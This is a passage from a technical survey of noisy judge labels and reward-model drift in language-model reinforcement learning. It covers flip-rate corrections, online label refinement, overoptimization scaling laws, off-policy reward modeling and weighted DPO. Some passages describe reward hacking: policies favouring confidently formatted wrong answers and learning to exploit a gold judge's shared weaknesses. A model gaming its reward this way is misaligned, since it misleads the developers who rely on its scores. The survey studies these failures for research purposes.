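If a judge's errors depend on an answer's style, some wrong answers can get larger advantages than correct ones even when J is well above zero. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers, 10% of plainly written wrong answers and 90% of heavily formatted wrong answers. Half of the policy's answers are correct, 45% are wrong and plain, and 5% are wrong and formatted. Then μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.18, so J is 0.62. The average advantage before division is +0.41 for the formatted wrong answers and +0.31 for the correct ones. Training therefore favours the formatted wrong answers most, and ν rises as they become more common.

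Errors that match the policy's own mistakes are also harmful. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests wrong reference answers after rechecking that they are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the answers initially collected as wrong were actually correct, and keeping them would have made training look more robust than it is. When the confirmed wrong references came from the model's own errors, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of references wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

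Another problem arises when every answer in a group gets the same score. Each score then equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This happens with a perfect judge when all the answers are right or all are wrong, but it also happens when the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when a judge's score is combined with a test of whether the answer works, only the test affects the ranking of answers in a group if the judge scores them all the same.

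Noise can also give equally good answers different advantages. If all eight answers are correct and the judge wrongly rejects one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. Random mistakes cancel out over many groups, but a judge that always rejects the same style will train the policy to avoid it.

### Backward and forward corrections

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for flip rates that depend only on correctness. The backward correction uses the same formula as CleanRM's estimate of the true label, applied to the judge's score r:

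corrected score = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ at 0.2 and ν at 0.1, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14.

The forward correction needs only μ, unlike the backward correction. It gives accepted answers a weight of μ and rejected answers a weight of μ − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training moves probability away from wrong answers. The forward correction for reward models is a different method with the same name.

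To estimate μ during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the checker's rejections to a small language-model judge. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. If the judge reviews 60 of the rejections and overturns 10, about 100 of the 600 were probably correct, so μ is about 100/(400 + 100), or 0.2. This assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer and that the judge is reliable.

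In simulations with μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, both corrections recovered most of the accuracy lost to noise on six mathematics benchmarks. With a real rule-based checker, Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points from the forward correction.

These gains are hard to explain from the formulas alone. The forward weight is the recorded score minus the constant 1 − μ, and subtracting the group average removes any constant. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also cancels the backward correction's scaling. Gupta and Joshi describe applying the corrections after this normalisation, which would avoid the problem, but Cai and colleagues' appendix normalises the backward-corrected scores. If they ran the experiments that way, the backward correction would have almost no effect.

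Their test of wrong flip rates is inconclusive. When the true flip rate ν was 0.1, backward correction scored 31.1% with the right value, 26.9% with an assumed ν of either 0.05 or 0.15, and about 30% with 0 or 0.2. Larger errors in ν lowered the score less than smaller ones, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the assumed rate.

### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues recognise that GRPO's normalisation cancels the backward correction, so they change the normalisation. One version uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Another divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation.

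They estimate the flip rates on 20% of the training problems, about 1,494 examples for the mathematics dataset GSM8K. They keep half of the reference answers correct and damage the rest by changing numbers or adding bugs to code. The judge is an existing reward model whose scores they convert to accept or reject, and they count how often it is wrong about each half. They then apply these two rates to every answer when training on the remaining problems.

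The table gives the results with Dr. GRPO. Accuracy is in percent, measured against the true answers or code tests.

| Task and policy | Judge | ν | μ | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B reward model | 0.22 | 0.32 | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.02 | 0.39 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B reward model | 0.22 | 0.32 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
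| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.02 | 0.39 | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| Code, Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.23 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| Code, Llama 3.2 1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.23 | 8.6 | 8.7 |

The largest gains are 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. However, the method uses one pair of flip rates for all answers, so the correction in Dr. GRPO multiplies every advantage by the same factor, 1/J, which is 1.7 for AceMath-7B-RM. Raising the learning rate by that factor and cutting β to 59% of its value should have much the same effect, so developers might get a similar gain from ordinary tuning without estimating flip rates.

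One of the simulated results fits this explanation. With μ at 0.2 and ν at 0.1, Llama 3.2 1B reached 71.0% after correction, compared with 65.7% when it trained on perfect scores. Removing noise can't explain why the corrected run did better than the noise-free one. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but the larger updates and relatively weaker KL penalty could also be responsible.

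Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. El Mansouri and colleagues tried the backward correction with GRPO's usual normalisation, which by their own argument should change nothing. Compared with no correction, accuracy was 3.7 points lower for one judge and 0.8 points higher for the other. They take the drop as evidence that the normalisation needs adjusting too, but it may also reflect variation between runs.

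A changed number may be easier or harder for a judge to spot than the policy's own mistakes, so flip rates measured on damaged answers may not apply during training.

### Online label refinement

Sometimes the checker works correctly but its answer key is wrong. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label inactive if the policy never produces the wrong reference answer. All the answers in the group then score zero, and the policy learns nothing from them. They call the label active if the policy sometimes produces the wrong reference answer, because training then rewards the mistake.

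Early in training, Yang and colleagues found, accuracy rose about equally on problems with correct and incorrect keys, because skills learned on the former carried over to the latter. Their method, online label refinement, uses this period to repair the key. After about five passes over the data, it replaces a reference answer with the policy's most common answer if two conditions hold:

- The share of the policy's attempts that agree with the most common answer has been rising over the passes.
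- The current most common answer is also the one that has led most often in earlier passes.

The researchers tested the method by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and corrupting 10–90% of the keys. Inactive labels were strings the model was unlikely to write, and active labels were wrong answers it had just produced. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 24.8% before training.

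| Share of wrong keys | Inactive, plain GRPO | Inactive, refined | Active, plain GRPO | Active, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

When half the keys were wrong, refinement nearly removed the damage from inactive labels. More than 90% of the replacement answers it chose were correct, and dropping either condition lowered that accuracy by about 20 points. The original keys still helped, since training on majority answers alone reached only 36.9%. At 90% active noise, refinement barely brought the model back to its starting level.

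A standard filter that keeps the examples with the lowest loss did badly, reaching 18.1% when half the keys were wrong and active. A low loss suggests a correct label in reward-model training, but in GRPO it often means that all the answers in a group got the same score, so the filter keeps prompts from which the model can learn little.

Online label refinement relies on the correct answer eventually becoming the policy's most common one. If the policy keeps favoring the same wrong answer, the method could replace a correct label with that answer. It also requires answers that a program can compare and count, so it suits mathematics better than essays.

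### Which judges train better policies

As in reward-model training, a judge's accuracy is only a rough guide to its usefulness. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. But in another study, replacing a rule-based checker with a far more accurate one improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

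One reason is that GRPO needs differences between the scores of the answers in a group. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often two answers in a group got the same score. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. The researchers trained two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B judging each answer against a list of criteria. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained models.

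One experiment compared having the judge mark each criterion true or false with having it rate each criterion from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings and produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they made its judgments less accurate in all four settings tested. Finer scores can therefore improve training even when they make the judge less accurate. However, most of the gains were small, and the final grader came from the same model family as GPT-OSS-20B, so the two may share biases.

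Reducing ties between scores helps only if the new differences reflect quality. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the top answer in a group with seven scores of 0.80 and one of 0.81 gets the same advantage as the top answer in a group with seven zeros and a one. A judge that breaks ties at random would therefore produce advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

Other changes affected training through accuracy as well as ties. Having the judge check all the criteria in one call is cheaper, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and increased ties in seven. It won only 6 of 16 training comparisons. Having the judge give its verdict before its critique produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings but did not consistently reduce ties. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it.

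In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, whose scores counted as correct, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to match it. They then trained policies with those judges and had the gold judge score the results. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge before policy training, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

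| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, learned to reason without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

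Judges' agreement did not predict the gold judge's scores for the policies they trained. The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, yet the gold judge's scores for its policies kept rising. When the judge did not reason, those scores eventually fell. Using a larger judge only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Reasoning judges that reasoned at greater length trained policies that the gold judge scored higher.

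These scores do not show that reasoning judges trained better policies, because Liu and colleagues found on inspection that the policies had learned to exploit weaknesses the gold judge shared. A language model also did the final grading in the medical and scientific experiments. Human ratings would be stronger evidence of which judge improved the answers.

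## Reward models trained on another policy's answers

A reward model learns from answers labelled earlier, unlike a judge that grades each answer as the policy writes it. Even if every label is correct, the reward model's scores can become unreliable as the policy's answers become less like the labelled ones.

### Off-policy updates and off-policy labels

Reinforcement learning algorithms already include one off-policy correction. To save computation, they take several gradient steps on each batch of answers, so after the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the usual remedy, which multiplies each answer's advantage by an importance weight:

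π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

Here π_old is the policy that generated the batch. If π_old gave an answer a probability of 0.010 and the updated policy gives the same answer 0.015, the weight is 1.5. The algorithm clips the weight, typically at 0.8 and 1.2, to limit how far a single batch can move the policy.

This weight corrects for which answers are in the batch, but not for errors in their advantages. If the reward model overrates an answer, the error passes into the update. The mismatch between π and π_old stays small because the algorithm soon discards the batch and samples another. But the reward model's training data do not change, so the gap between the labelled answers and the current ones can grow for as long as training lasts. Ackermann and colleagues therefore add a correction to the training of the reward model itself.

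### Early measurements of overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced the kind of gold-judge setup that Liu and colleagues later used. In this setup, a large "gold" reward model labels the training data for a smaller one and scores the policy throughout training. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, then stalled or fell.

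For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b). The second distance is e times the first, so the KL divergence there is e², or about 7.4, times as large. If the true reward peaks at a divergence of 10, the formula predicts that the gain will be gone at about 74.

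*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's comparisons as the gold standard and found that DPO and related methods follow the same curve. Overoptimization therefore occurs even without a separate reward model. The curve's exact shape is less certain, because a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

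### Why more of the same data may not help

These curves describe the fall in true reward without explaining it. Ackermann and colleagues offer an explanation with three premises:

1. Developers fit the reward model to comparisons between the starting model's answers.
2. Reinforcement learning moves the policy, so it writes different answers.
3. No setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true reward exactly, so the best fit is a compromise that depends on which answers are in the data.

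The reward model that best fits the old answers is therefore generally not the one that best fits the new answers, even with unlimited labels. So the policy that scores highest under the old reward model is generally not the best policy.

Suppose that an answer of z hundred words has a true reward of 4z − z², which rises up to 200 words and then falls. The reward model can only fit a straight line, and the starting model writes answers of up to 100 words. The best line for those answers adds about 3 points per hundred words, so training pushes the policy towards longer answers. Between 200 and 300 words, the best line would subtract about 1 point per hundred words, but the reward model still adds 3. More labels on short answers would make the estimate of that slope more precise without correcting the error on long answers.

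Ackermann and colleagues built a similar example with two-dimensional actions, a bumpy reward function and a reward model with only four hidden units. The reward model was accurate for the initial policy but became less so as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model with importance weights after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the best possible one in three rounds.

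### Would a better reward model solve the problem?

The first two premises describe ordinary practice, so the argument depends on the third. If a reward model could represent the true reward exactly, the same parameters would best fit both the old and the new answers. In the example, a model that could represent a quadratic curve could learn 4z − z² from short answers alone and correctly predict the fall in reward beyond 200 words. Importance weights would then only make the estimate noisier.

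Large reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, and some evidence suggests that this helps. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that reward models with 160 million parameters consistently produced better policies than ones with 70 million. A good judge can also stay accurate as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language-model judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct while Qwen3-1.7B trained on its scores. Over 25,600 answers per run, its probabilities had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional way of reading scores from the same judge. Its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The questions had an answer key, so the result may not carry over to matters of taste.

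Even a flexible reward model needs labelled answers like those the new policy writes. The starting model gives some probability to every answer the new policy might write, but a finite dataset can miss the rare ones. Ackermann and colleagues' dataset held 278,496 pairs, or about 557,000 answers. If the starting model wrote a certain kind of answer once in a billion tries, the dataset would have about a 0.06% chance of containing an example. Many reward models can fit the labelled answers equally well and disagree completely about the missing ones.

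Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put a limit on what a finite dataset can achieve. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

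σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The limit holds however well the developer fits the reward model, because the expected reward of an answer that never appeared in a comparison is only average. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 0.001, the second term in the minimum is 6.4, so the limit stays at 3.6σ even if the KL divergence grows beyond 6.4. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit only to 3.8σ.

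Independent rewards are a pessimistic assumption, since real reward models learn about an answer from similar ones. Still, Aouad and colleagues found comparably slow growth in experiments. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. As the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of ln M. For the smallest reward model, this fit had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for growth with ln M and 0.803 for growth with √M. The data therefore show strongly diminishing returns but not their exact form. All the candidate answers came from the starting model, so the experiment did not test a policy that had moved far from it.

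Importance weights can make an inflexible reward model fit the most relevant part of its data more closely, but they can't fix poor coverage because they don't supply labels for answers missing from the data.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

The reward model's loss should ideally be an average over pairs that the current policy π would write, but the available pairs came from the starting model π₀. A pair's probability under π is the product of four factors: the probability of the prompt, the probabilities of the two answers, and the probability that the judge prefers the recorded winner. Dividing by the same product under π₀ cancels the prompt and the judge, which leaves the importance weight

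w = [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] · [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write one answer and half as likely to write the other, w is 1.5. The corrected loss is

loss = −w · ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The weighted loss, averaged over the starting model's pairs, equals the ordinary loss on the current policy's pairs. Developers therefore need no new answers or labels, but they do need the starting model's probability for every answer, which rules out most public datasets. They must also assume that the prompts and the judge stay the same. The weight magnifies wrong labels as much as correct ones. Correcting router logs requires a similar weight, based on how likely the old router was to choose each model.

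Ackermann and colleagues bound the error of the reweighted fit. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

W · [4 · ℜ(n) + C · √(2 · ln(2/δ) / n)]

Here n is the number of labelled pairs, W is the largest possible weight and C is the largest possible loss on a pair. ℜ(n), the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily the reward model can fit random labels, and it normally shrinks like 1/√n. The bound goes to zero as n grows, whereas ordinary training can leave a gap that remains however large n gets. But offsetting a tenfold increase in W takes about a hundred times as many labels.

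Language models produce enormous weights because the ratios multiply across tokens. Suppose each token's ratio is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, independently of the others. The average weight is then 1, but the average squared weight is 1.25 to the power of the number of tokens. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of equally weighted pairs is

n_eff = n / (average of w²)

For pairs with ten tokens in total, about 11% of the data remain by this measure. For pairs of 50-token summaries, the average squared weight is about 5 billion, so a few of the 278,496 pairs would dominate the loss.

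*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) measures how far the policy has moved away from the reward model's training data using the chi-square divergence, which equals the average squared weight minus 1. The paper separates the part due to new prompts from the part due to the new policy. Ackermann and colleagues' weights address only the latter.

### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

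Off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM) is Ackermann and colleagues' practical version of the method. They train the language model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses the clipped weight described earlier and a value function, a network that predicts the expected reward. Each round has three steps:

1. Retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, using weights for the current policy.
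2. Reset the value function and make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty.
3. Train the policy on 100,000 more samples.

To control the variance, they shrink the weights in two ways. They replace π₀'s pair probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% of that probability and 10% of the current policy's, and they raise the result to the power η = 0.001. Both changes bring back some of the bias that weighting should remove.

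The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that labelled the comparisons without noise and judged the final policies. The table gives the percentage of the policies' answers it preferred to reference answers. The first row gives the average and standard deviation over three seeds, and the other rows are single runs. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO instead of PPO.

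| Task and model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 73.6 ± 1.7 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Short chats, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Short chats, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 69.5 |

In the summarization experiments, ordinary PPO trained on the same total of 300,000 samples, so longer policy training does not explain OCRM's advantage. The largest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, partly reflects a weak baseline, since DPO reached 64.8% on that task. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and final judge, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra reward-model training lengthened a run only from 549 to 653 minutes.

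### How much does the weighting contribute?

The gains are large, but they may have little to do with importance weighting. An exponent of 0.001 turns a weight of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, into 1.05. The mixture caps weights at 10 before applying the exponent, which limits them to 1.002 afterward. Pairs that have become very unlikely can lose somewhat more weight, but a raw weight of e^−50 still becomes 0.95. The retrained reward model is therefore trained on almost the same loss as the original.

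Ackermann and colleagues suggest that for answers of 106 tokens, their exponent is close to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios. The geometric mean would correspond to an exponent of about 0.009 for one answer, or 0.005 for a pair, so their setting is several times weaker.

They also tested parts of the method separately, in single runs with Pythia 1B on summaries.

| Method | Win rate (%) |
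|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO with value function reset | 60.0 |
| PPO with moving KL reference | 67.5 |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6 |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7 |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points between PPO and full OCRM, with no change to the reward model. It lets the policy move further from the starting model in total while still limiting how far it moves in each round. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also improved PPO but did not match OCRM.

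The remaining 4.2 points could come from the weights or from retraining. A retrained reward model may differ from the first by chance, for instance because it sees the data in a different order. If the policy has learned to exploit quirks of the first model, a second model with different quirks would stop rewarding that behaviour. Retraining the reward model with every weight set to 1 would test this, but Ackermann and colleagues report no such run.

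If the weights mattered much, strengthening them should have a consistent effect. The next table shows the results of strengthening them in two rounds of OCRM, with no mixture and a slightly different version of Pythia 1B. PPO scored 64.4% with this version.

| Exponent η | A weight of e^50 becomes | A weight of e^−50 becomes | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 74.3 |
| 0.003 | 1.16 | 0.86 | 70.0 |
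| 0.01 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 74.3 |
| 0.03 | 4.48 | 0.22 | 72.2 |

The win rate falls, rises and falls again as the weights get stronger. The differences are as large as the 4.2 points in question and look more like variation between runs. Every setting beat PPO but also moved the KL reference.

Shorter rounds gave worse policies, which also fits poorly with the idea that outdated reward models were the main problem, since retraining them more often should then help. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the value function is unreliable just after each reset, which would make frequent retraining perform worse for an unrelated reason. The two-dimensional experiment, which used the full weights, remains the best evidence that weighting can work. The language-model results show that the whole procedure improves on PPO, but not that the weights are the reason.

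### Fresh labels on current answers

The direct remedy is to collect new comparisons between the current policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs of answers in place of people, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy.

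Fresh labels substantially reduced overoptimization. With the first round's reward model, the true score collapsed and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same divergence. This held even when the reward model trained only on the latest round's labels, with no more labels than in the first round. The improvement in that case must therefore come from which answers the gold model labelled, so it supports the distribution-shift explanation more directly than the OCRM results do.

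Pooling the labels from all rounds worked even better, partly because it provided more data. The old labels probably also stayed useful because, in the best setup, each new policy started again from the original model and produced the same kinds of answers during training as earlier policies had. Averaging the scores or parameters of earlier reward models was less effective than pooling, though the gap narrowed with larger reward models.

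Restarting the policy from the original model was also the safest choice. Policies that had already overoptimized usually failed to recover when the researchers continued training them, even with a better reward model. The same problem could affect methods such as OCRM, which continue from the current policy and move the KL reference along with it. However, the two studies used different models and penalties, and OCRM kept improving through five rounds in a single run.

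Even with fresh labels, the gains flattened after about three rounds, and the distribution of the reward model's scores still drifted from the gold model's at high KL divergence. The models in this study were very small by current standards.

### Pseudo-labels

Fresh labels are expensive, so some methods use a model to produce them. Ackermann and colleagues compared OCRM with one that samples ten answers per prompt and groups those with equivalent meanings. If the largest group has at least four answers, the method labels one of its answers as better than an answer from another group. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it reached 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for PPO, and its results varied widely between seeds. It beat PPO in only one of four settings. The researchers wrote their own version because they found no public code, so the original might do better. Like online label refinement, the method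 can reinforce a mistake that the policy makes in most of its answers.

Huang and colleagues tested an even simpler method. The reward model scores a group of the current policy's answers, and its final layer is updated on a pair in which the highest-scoring answer is labeled the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. Adding this to GRPO raised the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 8B policy on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, from 29.5% to 32.0%. On summaries with Pythia 2.8B, it lowered the win rate from 75.2% to 67.0%. The pseudo-labels come from the reward model's own scores, so they can make it more confident but cannot correct its errors. They may not explain the whole drop on summaries, because a baseline whose reward model got extra training on real preference labels beforehand did about as badly, at 66.3%.

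Huang and colleagues' full method, R2M, also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy predicts each token. These change as the policy changes, and they contain some information about quality that the text-based score misses. With R2M, the same two win rates reached 35.6% and 81.0%. In a version of the Llama experiment that used a close relative of GRPO, replacing the hidden states with random noise cut the win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the 28.4% without R2M, so the improvement depends on information in the hidden states. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback labels from 72.3% to 78.6% without using new human labels in training.

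### Features that do not depend on the policy

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses the current policy's answers without labelling them. Its method, DIAL, gives a language model two output heads. The reward head is trained on the old labelled comparisons in the usual way. The critic head estimates the Wasserstein distance between the old and new answers' embeddings, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match the other. Training then adjusts the language model's embeddings to make that distance small. This is meant to make the reward head rely on features that mean the same thing in old and new answers.

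The theory behind DIAL bounds the reward model's error on new answers by

error on old answers + (K/2) · distance between old and new answers

where K limits how quickly the reward can change from one answer to a similar one. Each part of DIAL's training reduces one of these terms, at least as measured in the embeddings.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL during PPO on prompts that look harmful, where the policy had to either comply or refuse. After each pass of training, they sampled new answers and adapted the reward model to them. Over three seeds, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. The result is encouraging, but complying and refusing are easy to tell apart, and most of the paper's experiments test other kinds of shift, such as applying English labels to Korean text.

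Matching the two sets of embeddings can also match the wrong answers. In Wu and Choudhury's example, the odd one out is a vegetable among fruits in the old task and a fruit among vegetables in the new one. The model could align fruits with vegetables and learn the rule "not fruit", which is right for the old task but wrong for the new one. Policy drift creates a similar risk. If half the old answers are good but only a fifth of the new ones are, perfect alignment makes at least 30% of the new answers look like good old ones even though they are bad. DIAL could then hide the drop in quality that the reward model should detect.

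### Weighted preference optimization

DPO has the same mismatch when its preference pairs come from other models. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared UltraFeedback's answers to 2,000 prompts with answers that several starting models wrote themselves. All the models tended to give their own answers higher probability.

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, multiply the DPO loss on each pair by two weights, one for each answer. If they sampled pairs endlessly from the current policy and kept only those in the dataset, each pair would appear in proportion to π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x), so they base the weights on these probabilities. Because whole answers have tiny probabilities, in practice they use the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities. They also divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that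 point, so that answers typical of the policy get similar weights on every prompt.

Ackermann and colleagues object that Zhou and colleagues' weight is not a true importance weight, because it leaves out the answer's probability under the logging policy. Suppose the logging policy wrote style A in 90% of its answers and style B in 10%, while the current policy writes each half the time. The correct weights are 0.5/0.9 for A and 0.5/0.1 for B, which give the two styles equal total influence. Zhou and colleagues' weights are 0.5 for both, so A keeps nine times the influence of B. Their correction is exact only if the logging policy was equally likely to write every answer, but developers can use it on public datasets without knowing the logging policy's probabilities.

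Zhou and colleagues compared weighted and ordinary DPO on off-policy and hybrid data. The off-policy data were UltraFeedback pairs from other models. For each prompt in the hybrid data, they took five answers from the starting model and one from GPT-4 Turbo, and had GPT-4 Turbo grade all six. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five runs.

| Data | Loss | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
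|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | DPO | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| Off-policy | Weighted DPO | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| Hybrid | DPO | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| Hybrid | Weighted DPO | 42.0 | 45.8 |

Weighting added 4 to 6 points on off-policy data and 2 to 4 on hybrid data. With ordinary DPO, switching from off-policy to hybrid data added 16 to 17 points. Not all of that gain comes from the policy's own answers, because the hybrid data also included GPT-4 Turbo's answers and preferences, and the benchmark measures wins against GPT-4 Turbo.

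Weighting helped less consistently in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, where weighted DPO beat ordinary DPO in three of six settings. Weighted DPO scored 47.0% and ordinary DPO 43.7% in the only comparison with several seeds, which used Pythia 1B on summaries.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the rejected answer matters more than the preferred one. Weighting pairs only by the rejected answer's probability worked about as well as the full method, while weighting only by the preferred answer's probability usually did worse than plain DPO. This makes sense because the loss pushes probability away from rejected answers, and a policy gains little from avoiding an answer it would never write, but it can still learn from another model's good answer.

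### Online and offline preference data

Offline methods learn from a fixed set of comparisons, while online methods keep collecting comparisons between the current policy's answers. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) explains why online methods should need fewer comparisons. With n offline comparisons, the error shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C is larger when the policy that generated the data rarely writes the answers that the best policy would. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels. An online learner can use a first batch of about C comparisons to improve its policy. Its next batch then contains more of the answers that the best policy would write, so C falls during training. According to this analysis, ordinary online DPO achieves this improvement without any added exploration method.

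The advantage of on-policy data depends on a starting model that sometimes writes good answers. When Zhou and colleagues compared purely on-policy with purely off-policy data, on-policy data were better for Llama 3 8B, but off-policy data were slightly better for Mistral 7B. They attribute the difference to Mistral's weaker starting answers, which meant that its on-policy data compared poor answers with each other. Hybrid data gave the best results for both models.

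Online training also needs a judge throughout. Human judges are expensive, and a language model judge passes on its biases. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* uses a cheaper compromise, in which developers generate and label one batch of the policy's own answers before training and mix it with existing off-policy data. The batch covers the policy's initial answers but becomes outdated as the policy changes, so longer training may need another round of labels.

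## Routers trained on judge labels

Noisy labels can shrink every score difference in a reward model while the better answer still scores highest. The same shrinkage can change a router's choice, because the router compares the expected gain from an expensive model with its price, and noise shrinks the estimated gain but not the price.

### Noise against a cost threshold

Under the rule for two models, the router chooses the expensive one if and only if its expected gain m(q) exceeds w. Suppose a judge compares the two models' answers to each query and records 1 if the expensive model wins, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. If wins and losses flip with probability ε, the average label falls from m(q) to (1 − 2ε) · m(q). At ε = 0.2 the factor is 0.6, so a true gain of 0.25 produces an average label of 0.15. If w is 0.20, the router calls the cheap model when it should call the expensive one.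 It makes the same mistake on every query with a true gain between 0.20 and 0.33, however many labels it learns from.

A threshold on the win probability can err in either direction, because label flips pull every probability towards one half. At ε = 0.2, a true probability of 0.75 appears as 0.65, which falls below a threshold of 0.70. A true probability of 0.30 appears as 0.38, which exceeds a threshold of 0.35, so the router pays for a model that will probably lose.

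If all gains shrink by the same factor, the operator can lower the threshold by that factor too, from 0.20 to 0.12 in the first example. Operators who set the threshold by budget make this adjustment without knowing the flip rate. If they can afford the expensive model on 30% of queries, they pick the 30% with the largest estimated gains, and shrinking every gain by the same factor doesn't change the ranking.

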